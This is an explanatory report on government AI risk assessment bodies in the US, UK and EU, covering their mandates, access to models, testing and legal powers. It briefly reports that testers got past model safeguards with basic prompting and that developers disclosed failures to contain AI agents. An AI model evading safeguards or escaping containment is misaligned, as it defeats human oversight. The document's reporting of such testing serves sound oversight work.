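# Government bodies that produce AI risk assessment frameworks: mandates, methods and status

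## The bodies and what a risk assessment framework contains

An AI risk assessment framework is a written procedure for deciding which AI models to examine, how to test them, how to judge the danger and what to do about it. AI companies write them for their own products, and since 2023 several governments have assigned public bodies to work on the same problem. In the United States, the work falls mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and includes a small AI evaluation unit (the US centre). In Britain, the AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is part of the government and tests advanced models. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

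Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. An early official definition appears in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. It covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about people deliberately misusing a model or losing control of one. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop off the frontier when better ones appear, and anyone applying the definition has to add a measurable cut-off.

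### Why governments test models that developers have already tested

Developers of frontier models commonly publish their own safety assessments. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) told Parliament that it did not want to rely on these assessments because developers had no common standard of quality or consistency. It added that most evaluations took place inside the largest AI companies, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. The department wanted evaluators who were free of commercial pressure. It also argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, since those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge, and that ministers need to understand the technology better before they can regulate it well.

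Access to secret knowledge is the clearest reason to have a state body, because a nonprofit would find it much harder to test a model against classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. A competent nonprofit could still supply a common standard and an outside check, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the UK institute already faces growing competition from US nonprofits.

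Early British results gave some idea of what outside checks can find. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK institute then called itself, worked with the firm Faculty AI to attack the safeguards meant to stop misuse of language models. Users got past them immediately with basic prompting and obtained help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours. The institute also tracked a set of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the results explain why officials wanted to test models themselves.

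The department conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards work, and it said the institute would not declare any system safe. It hoped the evaluations would give early warning of the worst risks.

### The Bletchley summit and the first institutes

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the summit's declaration, governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing on developers. A further voluntary agreement gave governments a role in testing. According to the ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), participating countries undertook to develop state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Both sides accepted that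 models should be tested before and after release. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies before the summit at Britain's request.

Britain launched its institute at the summit. In the same week, the US Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American counterpart, to be based in NIST, in support of an executive order that President Biden had just signed. The British institute would mainly run evaluations and do research, while the American one would also evaluate the most advanced models but put more emphasis on NIST's traditional work: standards for testing and for labelling AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers.

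Other countries followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a global network of institutes. The network began work that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It completed its first guidance document in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the document as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

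The names have changed several times, which can make the history hard to follow:

- The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February 2025, according to a later note on the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).
- The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under a plan that NIST (2025) attributed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
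- The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
- The US centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

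The word "safety" no longer appears in any of the three names. In the United States, the substance of policy has partly changed too. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention from safety, meaning building human values into AI, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. In Britain, the new name changed less than might be expected. The AI Security Institute's research areas still include whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could control them if they did not.

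### The chain of parts

A complete framework has seven parts:

1. A mandate, by which some authority gives a named body the task.
2. A coverage rule, which separates the models to examine from the rest.
3. Access to those models, preferably before the public has it.
4. Tests of what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold.
5. A judgement of risk, in which someone compares the results with a level of danger that society will or will not accept.
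6. A consequence, such as release, delay, stronger safeguards or a ban.
7. Publication or review, so that other people can check the judgement and correct it.

Car safety is a familiar comparison. Garance Burke's Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes how the US road safety regulator crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, publishes it and sets national standards. Testing there leads to rules that manufacturers must obey.

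The early procedure that the UK's AI Safety Institute set out in February 2024 was strong on testing but weak on what followed. Ministers had given the institute its mandate, and companies gave it access to their models by agreement. It could not test every model, so it chose by estimated risk, using the amount of computation in training and the likely breadth of access as rough guides. It planned to use automated question sets, expert attacks on safeguards, comparisons of people working with and without a model, and trials of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision). It then handed over its findings but took no responsibility for release decisions. It kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and it aimed to publish only a selection of results.

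A gap anywhere in the chain weakens the parts around it. Nobody has to act on the scores from a good test if there is no agreed threshold, and even a strict threshold is useless if evaluators cannot get access to the model. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth*, and most of them fit somewhere on the chain. Britain has no statutory power to obtain access, no definition of acceptable harm against which to judge risk, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no power to halt a deployment and no compulsory reporting of incidents. Two of the other gaps, weak liability rules and poor protection for whistleblowers, belong to the wider law, so even a complete assessment procedure would not close them.

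### Four products that share the name

Officials and journalists use the word "framework" for at least four different things.

A voluntary risk-management guide advises organisations on how to manage risk. The standard example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2023) developed with considerable outside help. Organisations may follow all, part or none of it.

A testing protocol is narrower in purpose. It sets out how to run one kind of measurement so that other people can trust and compare the results. *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft NIST protocol open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers experiments on how much a model's help improves people's performance at a task. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) Such a protocol covers only the fourth of the seven parts of the chain.

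In a classified benchmark, the government keeps the test tasks, the pass mark or both secret. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directs agencies to develop one for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass the test, and it avoids giving attackers a list of useful tasks. It also prevents outside scientists from finding mistakes in the test.

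The EU AI Act places a binding legal duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A statutory framework is an assessment procedure that a legislature writes into law or requires by law. The United States has no federal statutory framework for frontier models, though the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have passed laws regulating such models.

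The word "framework", used loosely, can mislead people into thinking that companies must comply. In August 2026 the White House announced that its framework for testing AI was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the arrangement was voluntary, that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that officials would not release the framework itself, although it was unclassified. They still had not released it as of 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

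### Standards agencies, evaluation institutes and regulators

A standards agency develops measurement methods and documents them. NIST does this for many technologies. It cannot make a company adopt any of its AI guides, though a legislature, a court or a customer can require their use. The government is a large customer, and the US centre has an agreement, listed among NIST's notices, to help the federal purchasing agency evaluate AI systems during procurement. A supplier can still refuse the tests, but it risks losing the sale.

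An evaluation institute runs the tests, but it too needs a company's consent to test anything the company has not yet released. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's own description of its job, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The UK institute had no power under British law to insist on access, which resumed after 17 days.

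A developer's consent matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. The US centre assessed two such Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. However, an assessment done after release may come too late, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Institutes do have influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that a government finds. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that goodwill cannot guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

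A regulator has legal powers to compel, which may include demanding documents, inspecting premises, ordering changes or imposing fines, depending on the statute that created it. For frontier models, the EU AI Office comes closest to being a regulator. Britain and the United States deliberately chose not to give their institutes that role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated at the outset that its institute was not a regulator. In May 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", as reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

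Britain may be moving away from that position. In October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These powers could be difficult to enforce, because most of the developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the Commons committee regards as outside Britain's jurisdiction.

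## How the United States divides the task

No single American body handles every step from mandate to publication. The US centre, which is civilian, tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes advice on testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Congress set up neither arrangement. The centre began with a Commerce Department announcement, and the NSA took on its role in June 2026 under an executive order.

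### The legal basis of the US centre

Very little of the centre's work rests on statute, which only Congress can repeal. The rest depends on executive orders, which a president can revoke in a day, and on instructions from a cabinet secretary, who can change them with a press release.

The relevant law concerns NIST as a whole and does not mention the centre, which was created nearly three years later. Congress enacted this law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, on 1 January 2021. It added an AI chapter to the U.S. Code and a separate section on NIST (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). Under that section, NIST supports the development of AI standards and produces a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The Act also contains the legal definition of AI that later presidents have reused.

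President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI systems, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to carry out its share of the work.

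In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and that other frontier developers had not signed.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The institute remained in place; the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep, change or close it.

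The department chose to change it. In late May 2025 the planned new name was still the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, the date given in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks:

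- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.
- Assess how capable American and rival systems are, how widely people use foreign systems, and how international competition stands.
- Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems.
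- Develop evaluation methods with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". However, the old institute had no power to limit anyone, and testing by agreement continued under the new name. The substantive changes included concentrating evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and campaigning against foreign regulation. This last role fits poorly with the body's other tasks, because it may make it harder to persuade foreign governments that its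 measurements are neutral.

The second task covered only unclassified evaluations, which left room for another agency to lead the classified ones. Trump gave that work to the NSA a year later.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had commissioned in January. The plan recommended that the centre work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, examine rivals' systems for backdoors, and build and maintain security-related tests with the national security agencies and research institutions. It also proposed that the centre study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Much of this repeated Lutnick's list from June. Because the plan only recommended policy, it gave the centre political backing but no new legal powers.

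In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with more developers. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had also renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the centre's new directives. By then the centre had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on models that the public had still not seen.

The latest change of name followed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must use "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but the term means exactly what the statute already defines as artificial intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael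 Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The renaming made almost no difference to the centre's duties. NIST describes them in nearly the same words that Lutnick used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The authority behind each part of the work is now as follows:

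| Authority | What rests on it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute of 2020 | NIST's general work on AI standards and its voluntary risk guide | Congress |
| Executive orders | NIST's advisory role under Executive Order 14409; the term "super intelligence" | The President |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommended evaluations of frontier and foreign models | The President |
| Commerce Secretary's statement, June 2025 | The centre's present form and its six tasks | The Commerce Secretary |

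Testing models before release, the activity most relevant to frontier risk, depends on a cabinet secretary's statement and on companies' consent. Bills before Congress would establish the centre in law, but none has passed.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after a scare about AI and hacking. Anthropic had found that its model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations and people in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them. Section 3 of the order, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", provides for a similar staged release in which the government takes part.

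The Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary) and the Secretary of Homeland Security must build the system. The Secretary of War acts through the Director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. All three must consult the President's science adviser, the Commerce Secretary (acting through the Director of NIST) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. NIST therefore advises on the design but does not share responsibility for it. The system was due within 60 days, by 1 August 2026.

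The three officials had to deliver two products. One is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its own model scored.

The Director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other officials of the Department of War. Commerce and NIST, which were consulted about how to build the test, have no assigned part in applying it.

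The order does not make clear which decision it gives the NSA Director. It refers only to "such a determination", right after a sentence about the threshold, designating models and sharing assessments. Most commentators take the phrase to mean the decision that a particular model is covered, but it could also mean the choice of the threshold. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Ted Budd connects the Director's power with the sharing of assessments. Either of the first two readings gives the NSA the important decision, while the third would give it control over what developers find out.

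The other product is a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers, which must allow developers to do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property.
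3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access, in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers "can't decline the label." He is right that the order contains no procedure for contesting a designation. However, a designation does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything, and the NSA would need some form of access to test an unreleased model properly. The harm from an unwanted designation would come from how customers, investors or other officials reacted to it.

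Section 2 of the order, which deals with cyber defence, also uses the label. It tells CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain useful security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model can therefore receive the label because its capabilities would help attackers, and then be made available to defenders because the same capabilities help them too.

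The final clause of Section 3 of the order provides that the section must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary from Just Security, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through the order anyway, because it invokes no statute and Congress had passed no new law for the purpose.

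The clause applies only to section 3 and does not cancel powers that officials hold under other laws, such as export laws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in 2026 an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from the company's Mythos 5 model. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that if most large developers join a voluntary programme, the rest may face informal pressure to take part and damage to their reputations.

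### What the 30 days are

News reports often describe the access period as 30 days before public release. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* refers to access "prior to any public release". Breaking Defense describes 30 days "prior to publication", and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a month of "pre-publication access".

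The White House text is different. The period runs up to the planned release to other trusted partners, which are selected organisations such as infrastructure operators. The order sets no date for release to the public. If a developer follows the whole procedure, events happen in this sequence:

1. The NSA Director designates the model as a covered frontier model.
2. The government has access for up to 30 days.
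3. The trusted partners receive the model and use it for a period that the order does not specify.
4. The developer may release the model more widely, at a time and on terms that the order also leaves open.

If a developer gives the government access on 1 March and the trusted partners access on 31 March, the order would allow public release in April, in September or never. Just Security highlights the last possibility, in which the government, the developer and a few favoured firms keep a powerful model to themselves. The developer would have to be willing to give up ordinary sales, which would usually be expensive. But the order contains no published criteria for choosing partners, and the firms chosen could gain a long lead over their competitors.

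Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one week of access would still be within the terms of the framework as the order describes it. The order does not state what officials should do with the access, whether they may keep it afterwards, or what happens if they find something alarming near the end of the period. They can ask the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require it.

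The length of the period was nevertheless the main dispute before the signing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and in May Trump rejected it hours before a planned ceremony, saying he did not want to obstruct America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because it would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". Avoiding delays is plausible if a company can run the government's review alongside its own final preparations, but less certain once a stage for trusted partners comes between the review and the public release.

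The misreading matters when judging whether the government has enough time. The Congressional Research Service lists an insufficient review period among the order's possible weaknesses. Under the order's actual text, the trusted partners may have weeks or months more than the commonly assumed 30 days before criminals can try the model. They would use that time to repair their own systems.

### The limits of the order

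The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, as would a model that was difficult to control but not especially capable of cyberattacks. The US centre's mandate includes biological and chemical risks, but it gives the centre no power like the NSA's to designate a model, and the centre's findings do not trigger a staged release.

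The order also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with funds Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had made no specific request in its 2027 budget for one of the largest new tasks, a clearinghouse that collects information on software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Expanded cyber services for states and local authorities have the same problem.

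Finally, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer cannot use it to demand a review, see its scores or overturn a designation, and members of the public cannot use it to make the agencies test a model. Either might still have claims under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, published its analysis in July 2026, before the 60 days had passed. It identified several matters that the order did not settle. The order did not define a covered frontier model, because the benchmark was supposed to supply a definition later. It was also unclear what resources the agencies would have and which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark. The service warned that the programme would have gaps if major developers refused to join or if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly. It also warned that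 federal systems holding sensitive details of many frontier models would be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

The unreleased August framework may answer some of these questions.

### The companion memorandum

On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed a related directive on the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to 15 senior officials, including the Secretaries of War, Energy and the Treasury, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Cyber Director, but not the Commerce Secretary. The memorandum does not mention NIST.

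Much of the memorandum is about speed. Agencies must work closely with industry so that national security staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Agencies must also buy from several suppliers and make sure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend.

The memorandum also creates a line of risk assessment work separate from NIST's. Within 120 days (by 3 October), the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the Director of the NSA had to write a joint strategy for AI risk management, with basic security practices for the national security agencies. By the same deadline, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI systems used in national security. The methods may be classified where necessary. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

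The tests under NSPM-11 have a different purpose from the benchmark in the executive order. A military buyer wants to know whether a system works reliably, whether operators can steer and correct it, and whether an enemy could interfere with it. The executive order addresses the harm that other people could do with a commercial model. The same agency has a leading role in both, and knowledge from one could improve the other, but a model that easily passes the buyer's tests, such as a reliable and controllable hacking tool, could still be dangerous to release.

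NSPM-11 gives the NSA another channel to the developers. It directs officials to form partnerships with willing companies through the agency's AI Security Center. These may include joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their approaches to industry "when practicable", but it does not mention the US centre, whose mandate makes it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI systems.

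### Public guidance and a secret threshold

The two bodies now work under very different conditions. The centre's output is mostly public. NIST's notices for 2026 include a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. A researcher in another country who finds an error in the draft uplift protocol can report it to NIST.

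Only a small group can examine the NSA's benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public consultation usual for federal standards. The firm also suspects that foreign developers will hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, because their own governments might object.

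The NSA is well suited to this work because its staff know how real cyberattacks succeed, including methods that the government cannot reveal. A civilian agency of statisticians and standards engineers would need years to build the same expertise. But this expertise is a stronger reason to involve the NSA in the test than to give it control of the final decision. The order could have had the NSA measure the models while a civilian official set the threshold, or at least included NIST among those consulted on each designation.

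The NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One. The agency was already trying versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This gives the agency mixed incentives. It might label more models so that it can see them early, or fewer to keep its suppliers happy. The conflict is a weakness in the design even if neither happens, because the secrecy of the benchmark would make either very difficult to detect.

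It is unclear how far the programme had progressed. Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name any company or confirm that one had provided an unreleased model under the order. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. The centre evaluates some open-weight models, but its results do not determine whether a model counts as covered.

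A developer with a new closed model may therefore have to deal with government testers from both the centre, under its agreement with the company, and the agencies acting under Executive Order 14409. Neither the order nor the centre's mandate specifies whose finding prevails if the centre and the agencies disagree about a model's cyber capabilities, although the NSA Director's view prevails on the designation itself.

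In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as other members. The Treasury is one of the three departments responsible for building the classified benchmark.

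## Mandates in Britain, the European Union and Asia

The European Union and South Korea have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the models' risks, and officials in both can demand information. Britain, Japan and Singapore rely on companies to cooperate. China regulates public AI services strictly, but its guidance on the most serious risks is voluntary.

### Britain

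Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, and a week later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, published a document setting out its functions. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) described the institute's creation as the move of an existing taskforce into a more permanent structure. Parliament did not create the institute, which is a unit inside a government department, so ministers can rename, move or close it without a vote.

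In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same reorganisation set up an AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office to run AI strategy and promote growth. The institute can now reach the Prime Minister more directly with its warnings, but the ministers and officials above it are also responsible for increasing the country's use of AI.

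Donelan said the institute's first mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. In an early account of its work, the AI Safety Institute listed three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...", and it also develops and tests ways of reducing those risks. No version of the mission has included deciding whether a company may release a model.

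#### What the 2025 renaming changed

Officials gave conflicting accounts of the February 2025 change in the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". The technology department (DSIT, 2025) called it a "reset". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security had been the focus from the start (Fortune, 2025).

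Hogarth's description does not quite fit the original remit. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. After the renaming, the government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name was meant to emphasise the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

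The remit therefore dropped some social questions and gave more weight to crime, but it still covered loss of control. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. It also gave the institute a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

The AI Security Institute also continued some research on society. Its featured work includes large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion is closely related to misinformation, so the new boundary on the institute's work appears to exclude judgements about what people may say more than the study of influence.

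#### Powers and new tasks

The institute still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. By October 2026, access to American models had also become partly a diplomatic matter. When the government announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest models, it said this followed work with developers "and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

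On the same day, the AI minister compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors to oversee thousands of mills (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Narayan argued that laws achieve little unless the state has people able to enforce them, and praised the institute's "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". The institute has far more experts than the factory inspectorate had, but it has no right of entry, whereas the Factory Act of 1833 let inspectors enter a working mill and make binding rules for it.

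The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to obtain a statutory power over access. It also argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The institute would then be an adviser, and its scientists would not have to make political choices. Ministers would have to state those choices openly, which they have not yet done.

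Ministers have meanwhile added to the institute's work. Narayan gave it a significant role in developing technical standards and promised a first list of priorities that afternoon. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham set out four aims for an agreement:

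- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The institute already carries out the third aim by agreement. The second would be new, because British law does not oblige developers to report AI incidents. The government is considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its accompanying rules could cover serious incidents and near misses. The institute itself was one of four organisations, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*.

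The institute's most widely used product may be Inspect, a free, open-source tool for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They suggest that the institute could build on this by setting requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service would then certify. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's mandate, since it is currently a research body. The proposal would not need any American company's permission, but private certification of ordinary AI products would not replace early access to frontier models.

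### The European Union

The EU AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

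Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that could spread through the many products built on the model. A compute threshold is the main trigger. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

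1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that the Commission highlighted when enforcement began: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. This list is wider than the American benchmark, which covers only hacking, and it includes rights questions that Britain has moved away from.

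Article 55 does not specify much of the method. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, provides the details. A company can sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with Article 55, but it cannot opt out of the duties.

#### From a question to a ban

The Act gives enforcement powers over these models to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. A case could go through three stages.

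1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and other information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
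3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

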